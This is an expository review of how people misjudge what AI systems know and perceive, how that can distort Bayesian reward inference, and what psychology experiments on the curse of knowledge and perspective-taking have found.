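# Human misjudgments of what AI systems know, and their effect on inferring preferences

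## How a machine infers what a person wants, and what it assumes the person knows

Many AI systems have to work out what a person wants from what the person says, does or approves of. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene from an earlier experiment by the same researchers. A robot is tidying the middle of a long table while someone at one end watches a video. The person gets thirsty and asks, "Can you pass the cup?" They don't say where the cup is, and they assume the robot can see it at the other end of the table, where they left it. But the cup is outside the camera's view, which is less than a third as wide as a human's. Participants in the experiment assumed that the robot saw as widely as people do and expected it to hand over the cup.

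Such mistakes matter most for systems that draw lasting conclusions about people's preferences. These systems interpret each request or action using an assumption about what the person thinks the system already knows. People often misjudge what a system knows or can do, so they leave out what seems obvious, ask for things it cannot do, or never ask for help it could give. The system may then misread what they want.

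### Reward functions and Bayes' rule

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. For a robot, the outcomes are usually trajectories, which are whole courses of action, such as a path through a room. Writing a reward function by hand is hard because a rule that seems right to its designer can reward behavior that nobody wanted. Researchers have therefore turned to reward inference, which means estimating a person's reward function from what the person says, does or approves. The AI system or robot that makes the estimate is called the learner.

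The oldest form of reward inference, inverse reinforcement learning, works from demonstrations. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea to control theory in 1964 and says it reached AI in 2000, after which the field moved on to comparisons and language. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) adds evidence that people provide unintentionally. Someone who switches a robot off in a panic reveals that what it was about to do has a very low reward. A row of shoes by the front door is also evidence of what people want, because somebody made the effort to line them up.

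All of these can go through Bayes' rule. Belief in a preference after a message is proportional to the prior belief in that preference times the chance that a person with that preference would send the message:

P(preference | message) ∝ P(preference) × P(message | preference)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The learner computes the right-hand side for every candidate preference, then rescales the results so they add up to one. A "message" can be a sentence, a demonstration or a press of the off switch.

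The factor on the far right is the difficult one. The learner sees the message but not the process that produced it, so it needs a model of how people with a given preference behave. The usual model is noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with random errors:

P(choice | reward function) ∝ exp(reward of the choice / τ)

Here τ is a noise parameter. When it is close to zero, the person almost always takes the best option, and when it is very large, the person chooses almost at random. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, divide by τ and call it a temperature, while Jeon and colleagues multiply by its inverse, β. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least, for a person who settles for choices that are, on average, within some margin of the best.

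To apply the two formulas to made-up numbers, consider a person choosing between two routes to the same goal, one across a rug and one around it. The learner starts with even odds between two hypotheses. Either the person minds crossing the rug and scores the route around it 1 and the route across it 0, or the person doesn't mind and scores both 0. With τ = 1, a person who minds goes around the rug with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%, and a person who doesn't mind does so half the time. If the person goes around the rug, the learner's probability that the person minds rises from 50% to 59%. A second such choice raises it to 68%. The result also depends on how error-prone the learner assumes people are. With τ = 0.1, which treats people as nearly free of error, the first choice alone would have raised the probability to 67%.

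Sentences need one more step, because a sentence has no reward of its own. To give a reward to a sentence such as "Do not go over the water", Jeon and colleagues use a grounding function, which maps each thing the person could have said to the robot behavior that fits it. The learner then treats the sentence as a choice among possible sentences, each scored by the behavior it stands for. The learner has to assume which alternatives the person was choosing among, and Jeon and colleagues warn that this set is easy to get wrong because nobody observes it. The formula also assumes a single mapping from words to robot behavior, with no separate term for the behavior the person *expected*, so it does not account for a speaker who misjudges the robot and chooses words by a different mapping.

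### Common ground, and two ways of reading a person

What people can safely leave unsaid depends on their common ground, which is what they both know and know that they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the second condition with an example. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow, both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she emails them jointly, her visit is common ground, and Fred can ask Barney where they should take her without explaining that she is coming.

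The psychologist Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, distinguishes personal common ground, which comes from experiences that particular people have had together, from communal common ground, which people share because they belong to the same profession, city or language community. Chatbots have little of either. A chatbot has no hometown or college years to share with anyone, and nothing marks it as a member of a community beyond "English speakers", so a nuclear physicist, in Clark's example, has to wonder whether leptons are a safe topic. Assistants that keep a memory of past sessions have somewhat more in common with their users. But *The Severance Problem* (2026) argues that a model given a few fragments about a user may act as if it knew the person well, and so ask less about what is missing and extrapolate too confidently.

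Human conversation works despite gaps in common ground because people keep repairing them. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research that puts the rate at roughly one repair every 1.4 minutes. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports earlier findings that people were less likely to fix a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. A wrong guess about what the machine knows is therefore more likely to go unnoticed.

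Learners differ in how they interpret omissions. A literal learner assumes that the person is not trying to teach it. It treats an action or a sentence as a sign of what the person likes, and infers nothing from what they leave out. A pragmatic learner assumes that the person chose words or actions to inform it. It therefore takes an omission as evidence that the person doesn't care about the thing left out, since they would presumably have mentioned it otherwise.

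Milli and Dragan call the pragmatic learner a "pedagogic robot". *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) builds this learner for language by modeling how a speaker chooses from a set of possible utterances, then inverting the model to infer the reward function behind the chosen utterance.

### Who is wrong about what

Three mistakes can spoil the inference, and they are easy to confuse because all of them can end in the same wrong estimate.

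A machine can misread what a person wants if it ignores the person's false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers someone walking through town to find a place to eat, where the noodle shop is closed. If the walker firmly believes the shop is open, the route makes most sense as an attempt to get noodles. A learner that assumes the walker knows everything has to explain the route another way, for instance as a detour to avoid the temptation of a donut store. Treating the mistake as random noise works poorly, because real errors are systematic. The paper illustrates this with a different error, the tendency to give in to whatever is close at hand. After an agent chose the donut store twice and a vegetarian cafe once, a model that included this bias still gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe,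 while a model without it inferred a preference for donuts.

A person can also be wrong about the learner. The thirsty speaker at the table knows where the cup is and what it is for, and is mistaken only about the robot. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, notes that while the robot estimates what the person wants, the person also has to estimate what is going on inside the robot. Researchers call the result a partner model, which is a person's beliefs about what a conversational partner, human or machine, knows and can do.

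The learner's model of the person can be wrong, a problem called misspecification. Milli and Dragan describe a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is acceptable. Someone who doesn't mind walking on the grass, and isn't trying to teach the robot, might take either path. But a pragmatic robot assumes the person is teaching it, so it expects them to walk on the grass if the grass is acceptable. It therefore treats their staying on the pavement as strong evidence that the grass is off limits. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) finds a similar failure in simulated conversation. When a pragmatic listener overestimated how far ahead the speaker was planning, it overgeneralized and did worse than a literal listener.

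The subject here is the person's mistake about the learner, and the way it brings about the learner's mistake about the person. The mechanism is visible in Bayes' rule. What a real person says depends on two things, so the factor that the learner needs is really

P(message | preference, what the person believes about the learner)

A learner that leaves out the second condition in effect treats the person's partner model as accurate. For example, a vegetarian might ask an assistant to book a restaurant without mentioning their diet, because they mentioned it months ago in a conversation that the assistant did not keep. A literal learner learns nothing about diet from the request and keeps its prior belief. Although both learners calculate correctly, a pragmatic learner can end up further from the truth than it started, because it counts the silence as a sign that diet does not matter.

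The gap often does no harm, because the default happens to be right. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that language models could infer 41.1% of unspecified requirements. Researchers have measured separate links in the chain from a person's misjudgment of a machine to a wrong estimate of that person's preferences, but no experiment up to late 2026 appears to have followed the whole chain. The connection between the links therefore rests on argument and mathematical models.

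### Misjudging abilities, perception and knowledge

People can overestimate or underestimate what a learner can do, what it perceives or what it knows.

The example for abilities comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare pairs of behaviors and the system adjusts to their preferences. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or by a longer, safer one. Someone who overestimates the car's driving ability will prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may go over the edge. Someone who underestimates it will prefer the longer road, which wastes time if the car could have driven the cliff road safely. Both people may want the same quick, safe arrival, but a learner that explains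 their answers by reward alone would have to infer that one of them cares less about safety.

This link, at least, has some direct evidence. Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. When the participants then compared other clips, those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no such video.

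The cup is a case of expecting too much of a machine's perception, and Wang and colleagues followed it up with an experiment. Forty-one participants assembled a model airplane with parts and tools placed in front of Pepper, a humanoid robot with a 54.4-degree field of view. For each object, they guessed whether the robot could see it. If they thought it could, they asked the robot to hand the object over, and if not, they said they would take it themselves. Without any visual aid, they were right 66% of the time, and the statistical evidence that they did better than chance (50%) was inconclusive. Their confidence still averaged 5.7 on a seven-point scale. The 66% combines objects inside and outside the robot's view, so it does not show how many of the wrong guesses overestimated what the robot could see.

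Some participants certainly underestimated what the robot could see. In one condition, augmented-reality panels ran from the robot's head to the table to mark the edges of its view. A few participants thought the panels themselves were cones of vision, and one thought the robot couldn't see a screwdriver because it lay outside the cone. Such mistakes can mislead reward inference. In this experiment, "I'll take it myself" meant "I think you can't see it", but a learner that assumed the person knew what the robot could see could infer that the person wanted to do the job unaided.

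A person who underestimates what a machine knows may teach it things it has already learned. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, imagine a family that teaches a robot to set the table over a week. One member teaches it where the utensils go on Monday, and another corrects the position of the mugs on Thursday. The first, who wasn't there on Thursday, then teaches mug placement again. Mirenzi and Admoni use the term "teacher-model drift" for this gap between what the teacher thinks the learner knows and what it has learned. In their account, the main effect is wasted lessons, since the repeated example adds little information. The harm could be greater with a pragmatic learner, which might mistake a lesson that looks deliberate for a correction.

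People who overestimate what an AI system knows do the opposite and make underspecified requests, which leave out something the system needs to do what they want. In a hypothetical case from Abbaschian, a head of state tells an AI assistant to draft a letter to a defense ministry but doesn't say whether the letter should ask for preparations or order action, because the difference is obvious to the speaker. The assistant chooses the graver reading, and nothing in the exchange reveals that another was possible. People also leave out needed information when they talk to each other. Since 1989, experimenters have studied this habit as the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of judging what an uninformed person would think about something you already know.

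## 1989 to 2005: experiments find speakers expecting too much of listeners

### Knowing too much to judge what others know

The name "curse of knowledge" comes from an experiment on company earnings. Economists usually assumed that people with more information could work out what people with less information would think. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested that assumption. First, 51 students at the Wharton business school read reports on eight real companies, including their earnings per share from 1970 to 1979, and predicted each company's 1980 earnings. They earned a dollar for every prediction within 10% of the actual figure. Two months later, two groups of nine other students read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added. They then traded an asset that paid out the original 51 students' average prediction. To price it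 correctly, the traders had to ignore the actual earnings, because the original students had never seen them.

The traders could not ignore it. Their prices and guesses fell between what the first group had predicted and what the companies had really earned. Camerer and colleagues measured the bias with a weight, w:

informed person's guess = w × (what the informed person knows) + (1 − w) × (what an uninformed person would predict)

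A w of 0 means there is no bias, and a w of 1 means the informed person assumes that everyone else knows the answer too. In a hypothetical example, if the first group predicted $3 and the company earned $4, a trader who guessed that the first group had predicted $3.50 would have a w of 0.5.

One of the reports illustrates how the bias might arise. The chemical company Diamond Shamrock earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would probably matter less in 1980. To a reader who already knows the 1980 figure, that remark stands out because it explains the increase, and so it seems to give the answer away. A reader who doesn't know the figure might pass over it.

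Payment and practice did not remove the bias. Thirty-two business students made the same guesses without trading, again earning a dollar for each guess within 10%. Thirteen learned the right answer after every guess, yet they did no better overall than the 19 who got no feedback. With groups that small, the comparison could easily have missed a modest improvement. Trading reduced the bias by about half, apparently because the less biased traders were slightly more active. Another 31 students, who didn't know the 1980 earnings, guessed the first group's predictions without any consistent error, so knowing the earnings seems to have caused the bias.

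Unlike that experiment, Elizabeth Newton's unpublished 1990 Stanford dissertation required participants to get a message across to a listener. According to *Auditory hindsight bias* (Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues, 2012), "tappers" chose from 25 familiar songs and tapped out the rhythm, and listeners tried to name the song. The tappers predicted that listeners would succeed about half the time, but listeners rarely did. *Tappers and Listeners*, from The Pastor's Workshop, reproduces a popular retelling that gives the often-quoted success rate of 2.5%, or three songs out of 120. Tappers probably overestimated listeners' success because they heard the melody in their heads as they tapped, while listeners heard only knocking.

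A prediction of 50% could also mean that the tappers had no idea and picked the middle of the scale. Bernstein and colleagues tested this possibility with recordings of common words, filtering out the higher frequencies until the words were hard to make out. Seventy-eight undergraduates identified 19% of the muffled words when they heard them without help. When they heard the clear version first, they estimated that 54% of their peers would recognize the muffled one. The researchers then repeated the test with less muffled words, of which new listeners could identify 49%. If participants had been picking the middle, their estimates would have stayed near 50%. Instead, the average estimate rose to 77.5%, so participants were responding to how clear the words sounded to them. Participants who had read a warning about the bias still estimated 48%, against an actual rate of 9%, although only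 seven people made those estimates.

### How speaking adds to the problem

*Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), by the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly, tested spoken sentences, a more ordinary way to communicate than tapping. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, 40 pairs of participants, mostly undergraduates there, worked through 16 ambiguous sentences. Twelve were ambiguous in structure. In one, Angela killed "the man with the gun", and either of them could have had the gun. The other four contained a word with two meanings, such as "banks". The speaker read each sentence to the listener, trying to convey a particular meaning, and then immediately turned around so as not to see the listener's expression. The speaker judged whether the listener had understood, and the listener chose a meaning and rated their own confidence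 in it.

Speakers believed that listeners had understood them 72% of the time. Listeners had actually understood 61% of the sentences.

Speakers wrongly expected success more often than they wrongly expected failure. Schonwlad's article for the university's news office, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reported two further figures, 46% and 12%. The first is best read as the share of misunderstood sentences that speakers thought had succeeded, and the second as the share of understood sentences that speakers thought had failed. On that reading, speakers expected success for 46% of the 39% of sentences that listeners misunderstood and for 88% of the 61% that they understood, which adds up to the reported 72%. Both news accounts instead describe the 46% as the share of supposedly successful sentences that had failed, which does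 not fit the totals.

The speakers made these mistakes even though they knew every sentence was ambiguous. They overestimated more with ambiguous structures than with ambiguous words. Henly's explanation was that people realize tone of voice cannot show which meaning of "letter" they intend, but believe it can show who had the gun. Watching the listeners for signs of confusion would have helped little, because they were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood.

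In a second experiment, 37 new participants listened to recordings of the speakers. These overhearers knew the intended meaning of each sentence and judged which meaning the listener had taken from it. They estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly less than the true figure.

This result is hard to explain by the curse of knowledge alone. The overhearers also knew what each sentence was supposed to mean, so if that knowledge were enough to make an ambiguous sentence seem clear, they should have overestimated too. Keysar and Henly concluded that the act of speaking also contributes to the overestimation, and Keysar suggested several possible reasons. Speaking takes mental effort, which leaves less attention for judging the result. Speakers also know which pauses and stresses they used to signal the meaning, and may assume that the listener caught them. And people tend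 to overrate their control over things they do themselves, as when they prefer lottery tickets whose numbers they picked. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other.

The overhearers' results don't show that knowledge is harmless, because the students who heard the muffled words weren't speaking either and still overestimated by a wide margin. One possible reason for the difference is that hearing a word clearly changes how its muffled version sounds, while someone who knows who had the gun can still notice the sentence's other meaning. If speaking is part of the problem, a colleague who knows what someone wants from an AI system might still notice an ambiguity in the request that its writer missed. The experiment with overhearers makes that plausible, but it tested only short spoken sentences between people.

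The speakers also had to read ambiguous sentences written by the researchers, and people may avoid such ambiguities when they choose their own words. Keysar and Henly acknowledged this potential weakness. They expected overconfidence to be worse in ordinary conversation, where nothing warns people that what they are saying is ambiguous, but they did not measure this.

Writing removes pauses and stresses, and people do not seem to allow for the loss. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments on how well people convey emotion and tone by email. People tended to think that they communicated better than they did. The last two experiments pointed to egocentric bias as the cause. Writers "hear" a sentence in the tone they intend, much as tappers hear the tune, and find it hard to imagine the sentence without that tone. Emailing is closer than speaking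 to typing a request to a chatbot. But these experiments tested how well people convey tone, not whether they leave out facts, such as the budget for a trip they want planned.

### Listeners who forget what the speaker cannot see

Listeners, too, can lose track of what the other person knows. The best-known evidence comes from a game called the director task. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000), Keysar, Barr and colleagues seated a participant and a "director" on opposite sides of an upright grid with 16 compartments, some of which held small objects. They blocked some compartments on the director's side, so the participant could see objects that the director could not. The director told the participant where to move the objects. Participants thought the director was another volunteer, but he was a research assistant following a script.

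In one round the participant could see three candles and the director could see two. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the two that both people could see. But the smallest of the three was in a compartment blocked from the director's view, so a participant who went by their own view would pick the wrong candle.

The 20 participants reached for the hidden object in 23% of the critical trials. In 17% they moved it, and in the other 6% they corrected themselves in time. They never reached for the blocked compartment when it held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey in place of the candle. An eye tracker recorded that, on average, participants looked at the hidden object about 0.6 seconds before they first looked at the right one. They also took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object than in trials with an irrelevant object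 in the blocked compartment.

A second experiment tested whether participants had failed to notice which objects the director couldn't see. Forty new participants put the objects in the blocked compartments themselves before the game began, and they still reached for the hidden object 20% of the time.

*Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003) went further by having the participant hide an object in a bag, so that only the participant knew what was inside. The director might then ask for "the tape", meaning a cassette in plain view, when the bag held a roll of sticky tape. Participants tried to move the hidden object in 30% of such cases, and 71% of participants did so at least once in four opportunities. The researchers argued that adults can reason about what other people believe and want, an ability called theory of mind, but do not reliably use it to interpret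 what others do.

These errors show that people can know that someone lacks a piece of information and still fail to use that fact when they need it. They are not direct evidence about people who give instructions to machines, because the listener made all of them. When a person instructs a machine, the machine is the listener and the person is the director, and the director in this task followed a script and had no chance to misjudge what the participant knew.

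*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* argues that the script's instructions gave less information than a real speaker would, and that listeners who expected normal cooperation were behaving sensibly. Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that the task is a reliable test of theory of mind.

### Anchoring and adjustment

The eye movements in the director task suggest that people consider their own view first and the other person's afterwards. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, turned this into a general account. To judge how something will look to someone else, people start with their own view of it, which serves as an anchor. If they have reason to think the other person sees it differently, they move their estimate away from the anchor in steps, checking each time whether the new estimate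 is plausible, and stop at the first one that seems good enough.

The bias comes from where people stop adjusting their estimates. Usually a range of estimates would seem plausible, and someone who starts from their own perspective stops at the first plausible one they reach. They adjust in the right direction but tend not to adjust enough.

The first of their five experiments measured how much people correct. Seventy University of Chicago undergraduates read short stories about a man named Tom and then heard phone messages he had left for friends. In one, Tom told a friend that he had to see a comedian himself "to believe how hilarious he really is". Some participants had read that Tom loved the show, and others that he hated it. One group of participants judged whether Tom was being sarcastic, and the other judged whether the friend, who knew nothing about Tom's evening, would take the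 message as sarcastic.

Participants answered on a scale from −1 (not sarcastic) to 1 (sarcastic). When they judged what Tom meant, their answers averaged 0.61 for the unhappy stories and −0.52 for the happy ones, a gap of 1.13. When they judged what the friend would think, the averages were 0.34 and −0.27, a gap of 0.61. The friend heard the same recording in both cases and didn't know the story, so the correct gap was zero. The participants' correction removed a little less than half of the gap.

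If correction happens in steps, it should take time, and hurrying people should make them more egocentric. In the second experiment, 96 undergraduates judged similar messages. Half had three seconds to answer, and the computer told the other half to take their time. Hurried participants who had read an unhappy story expected the friend to hear sarcasm 66% of the time, compared with 28% for those who had read a happy one. Among unhurried participants, the figures were 50% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hurried participants also answered faster when they said the friend would agree with them (0.82 seconds on average) than when they said the friend would not (1.01 seconds).

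Rewarding accuracy had a similar effect to giving people extra time. The researchers told 61 students leaving a university dining hall in Vancouver which of two drinks was Coke and which was Pepsi, then had them taste both. The students then estimated what percentage of people could tell the drinks apart without being told. In an earlier test, people without that information had been right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Students with no incentive estimated 64.8%, while those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate estimate said 54.4%. Since 50% was both the correct answer and the middle of the scale, it is hard to tell whether the incentive made students think more carefully about other people or just made them more cautious.

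This does not necessarily conflict with the earnings experiment, where participants were biased even though they were paid small amounts for accuracy. Camerer and colleagues had no unpaid group making the same guesses, so the bias might have been larger without the payments.

The fifth experiment tested why people stop too soon. In it, 78 Harvard undergraduates judged how 100 readers without the background would interpret the ambiguous messages, now presented as emails. Some gave a single estimate, while others gave the lowest and highest percentages that seemed plausible. The results without time pressure were as follows.

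| Story the participant had read | Single estimate of readers who would find the email sincere | Plausible range given by other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappy (email meant sarcastically) | 61% | 59% to 73% |
| Happy (email meant sincerely) | 78% | 64% to 78% |

In both cases the single estimate was close to the end of the range nearest the participant's own interpretation. Epley and colleagues used this to argue against a rival explanation, in which people blend their own view with the other person's and give their own too much weight. Blending should have produced estimates near the middle of the range. Under time pressure, the single estimates moved to 44% and 83%, outside the ranges, while the ranges hardly changed.

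The fourth experiment provides weaker support. While nodding or shaking their heads, participants who knew the "hidden message" in a song played backward estimated how many other people would hear it. The theory predicted that nodding would make participants accept an early estimate and so stay closer to their own view. The overall pattern fitted this prediction, but neither of the two differences behind it was statistically significant on its own.

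If people also use themselves as the starting point when they think about a machine, they can be expected to leave out more of what an AI system needs when they type a request in a hurry, and less when they have a reason to get it right. These experiments did not test whether people think about machines this way, because every partner was human.

Epley and colleagues expected anchoring to matter less for close friends and family, whose views people already know, and for groups so different that one's own view seems irrelevant or a stereotype comes to mind first. They may have been too optimistic about friends. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Carter, Epley and colleagues later found that people made more egocentric errors when following a friend's directions than a stranger's, and overestimated their own clarity more with friends and spouses. The exception for very different groups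 could well apply to machines. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a calculator may start from a stereotype about computers and expect too little of it, while someone who thinks of it as a kind of person may start from their own knowledge and correct too little.

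## 2007 to 2026: how large the bias is and when people overcome it

Most experiments up to 2005 tested a few dozen students each. Effects found in small groups often shrink when researchers repeat the experiment with more people, as happened with one of the best-known demonstrations of the curse of knowledge.

### The violin task

The demonstration grew out of a test for young children, who watch someone move a toy while its owner is away and then say where the owner will look for it. Adults find this easy, so the psychologists Birch and Bloom made the test more sensitive by asking adults for percentages in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007). In the story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. While she is away, her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four containers, so that a red one now stands where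 the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. The blue container is by far the most likely, because Vicki saw none of this.

Participants who read only that Denise had moved the violin to "another container" gave the red container 23% on average. Those who read that the violin was in the red container gave that container 34%. A third group, who read that it was in a purple container in a different spot from Vicki's hiding place, gave the red one 19%. Birch and Bloom concluded that people let their own knowledge influence a prediction when they can find a plausible reason for it, in this case that Vicki might go back to her original hiding place.

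Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the task in seven experiments with 3,074 participants. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The effect of knowing that the violin was in the red container fell from 0.469 in the original study to 0.20 across the seven new experiments. The difference between the groups told "red" and "purple" fell from 0.645 to 0.24. With about 50 people per group, the original study had only a 17% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20.

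Some of the new results are also hard to explain by the curse of knowledge. In the second experiment, people who didn't know where the violin was gave the red container a probability of 22%. People who knew it was in the purple container gave the red one 31%, and people who read a version in which Denise only rearranged the containers gave it 29%. Neither of the last two groups had any reason to think that the violin was in the red container.

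The size of the effect is still uncertain. *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* (Farrar and Ostojić, 2018) used a similar story about a ball, and its first experiment found an effect of about 0.5 when the character had the same ethnic background as the participants.

In the larger experiments, people's own knowledge had less influence on their predictions of where a character in a story would search. The violin task involves no communication, so the result provides little evidence about how much speakers overestimate their success at communicating. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that the effect may be too small to matter when people judge each other's perspectives in real life. That may be right for predictions like those in the violin task, but later experiments on communication found much larger errors.

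### Overestimating success without a shared language

For *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), Lau and colleagues recruited 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, most of them in Beijing, and seated each pair back to back. The speaker in each pair said 12 phrases in Chinese. Each phrase had four possible meanings, and the speaker tried to convey one assigned at random. "What have you been up to?", for example, could hint that the other person had been unfaithful, show suspicion of a planned surprise, express anger at someone who was half an hour late, or ask for news.

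After each phrase, the listener picked a meaning and said whether they thought the choice was right. The speaker judged whether the listener had understood and whether someone who knew no Chinese could identify the meaning from a recording. The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. These listeners had English versions of the phrases and the possible meanings, so they knew what the words meant and had to judge the speaker's intention from the voice.

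Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Chinese listeners were right 44% of the time, while speakers estimated 70% and the listeners themselves estimated 85%. The Americans were right 35% of the time, while speakers estimated 50% and the Americans themselves estimated 65%.

The speakers allowed for the language barrier by lowering their estimate by 20 points for the Americans, although the real difference was only 9 points. They still overestimated the Americans' understanding because their estimate for fellow Mandarin speakers was already 26 points too high.

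The curse of knowledge does not explain the listeners' errors, because nobody had told them the intended meaning. They may have settled on one meaning and then given too little thought to the other three.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the average correlation between the two was 0.23 for the Chinese speakers and 0.17 for the Chinese listeners. For the Americans' answers, it was 0.09 for the speakers and 0.15 for the listeners. Doubt would therefore have done little to prompt a correction when one was needed. For 61% of the phrases in the Chinese pairs, both people believed the listener had understood, but in 48% of those cases the listener had not. So for nearly three in ten of all the phrases, the listener misunderstood and neither person noticed.

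The difficulty of the task may explain part of the overestimation. People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, point out that someone who is right about 42% of the time has more room to guess too high than too low. The researchers measured the 26-point gap using phrases they chose for their ambiguity and presented without context, so it does not estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong.

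Lau and colleagues caution that their method allowed no feedback or turn-taking. They think the findings apply directly to one-way messages such as emails, voicemails and notes, and more tentatively to conversation, where people can notice a misunderstanding and repair it. But they doubt that conversation always corrects such errors, citing a hospital study of interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming intern did not identify the information that the departing intern considered most important, yet the interns rated the handovers highly.

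Feedback can itself be ambiguous. Lau and colleagues tell of a travel agent who asked a man named Y. Bassok for his first initial and last name. He said "Y", and the agent, hearing "why", explained that she needed it for the reservation. He realized what had happened, explained that Y was his initial and spelled out his surname. The agent apparently heard the last two letters as the word "OK", because the ticket she sent was made out to Y. Bass.

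### Friends, spouses and related languages

Speakers in the Chinese experiment overestimated more when the listener shared their language. Earlier work had found a similar pattern with friends. In *The closeness-communication bias* (2011), Savitsky and colleagues had 96 University of Chicago students play the director task with either a friend or a stranger as the director. Listeners moved an object that the director couldn't see in 24% of the critical trials with a friend and 15% with a stranger.

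In the eye-tracking data, listeners were about as likely to look at the hidden object at least once with friends (63%) as with strangers (65%), but they took longer to correct themselves with friends. This suggests that the difference between friends and strangers arose during correction, which fits the anchoring account if people try less hard to adjust when they expect the other person to think as they do.

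Savitsky and colleagues then tested speakers, using ambiguous phrases that Lau and colleagues later adapted. Thirty pairs of student friends and 24 couples, married for more than 14 years on average, took part. Each speaker addressed a friend or spouse and two strangers at the same time. Speakers expected the person they knew to understand more of the phrases than the strangers would. Married speakers' confidence that they had been clear averaged 6.3 out of 10 for their spouse and 5.0 for the strangers. Spouses did no measurably better than strangers, and friends did only slightly better, a difference that could be due to chance.

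Kenneth Savitsky, the study's lead author, suggested in the University of Chicago's *Couples sometimes communicate no better than strangers, study finds* that closeness itself leads people to stop taking the other person's perspective when they are rushed or preoccupied. His colleague Boaz Keysar added that people automatically give strangers more information. If so, people would make shorter and less complete requests to a familiar partner. But the experiments with phrases did not test this, because the researchers supplied the words.

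The findings do not mean that friends communicate badly. Savitsky and colleagues note that friends may feel freer to ask for clarification, and that people who work together on a narrow range of tasks, such as a chef and a sous-chef, may understand each other with very few words. Misunderstandings arise when people assume this understanding extends to things they have never discussed.

Ren and colleagues tested the effect of closeness between languages. They recorded speakers of Spanish and of Northern Jiangsu Chinese, a dialect related to Mandarin, each saying 12 ambiguous sentences. Native Italian and Mandarin speakers listened to one language or the other, with a translation of each sentence in front of them, and chose among four possible meanings. For comparison, native Spanish speakers listened to the Spanish recordings.

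| Listeners | Language they heard | Correct answers | Answers they believed correct | Overestimate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 Italian speakers, each hearing one language | Spanish | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 26% | 54% | 28 |
| 296 Mandarin speakers, each hearing one language | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 30% | 83% | 53 |
| | Spanish | 32% | 77% | 45 |
| 259 Spanish speakers | Spanish | 42% | 89% | 48 |

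Italian and Mandarin speakers both overestimated more with the language related to their own. Task difficulty cannot explain this, because Italian speakers found Spanish easier than Chinese and so should have overestimated less with Spanish. Mandarin speakers were no more accurate with the related dialect than with Spanish, but they were more confident.

Ren and colleagues conclude that familiarity raises confidence, which leads people to overestimate their understanding. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, since the effect of language largely disappeared once they accounted for confidence. But the analysis is weak evidence about cause, because both measures come from listeners judging the same answers, and someone who feels confident in an answer will tend to say it is right.

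Some evidence suggests that the pattern starts early. The University of Konstanz's *Closeness-communication bias* describes a study in which children aged four to six overestimated how much information their caregivers shared with them.

Results from the violin task are mixed on whether apparent closeness makes people more egocentric in general. Farrar and Ostojić describe an earlier experiment in which German participants were biased by their own knowledge when the character was German, but not when she was Turkish. Their own three experiments, with a total of 1,308 participants, tested a wider range of characters. British and American participants of white Western European descent read about a person of similar background, a West African person or a dog. In the first experiment, participants who knew where the ball was gave that location 13 more percentage points than uninformed participants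 did when the character was similar to them, 8 more when the character was West African and 14 more when it was a dog.

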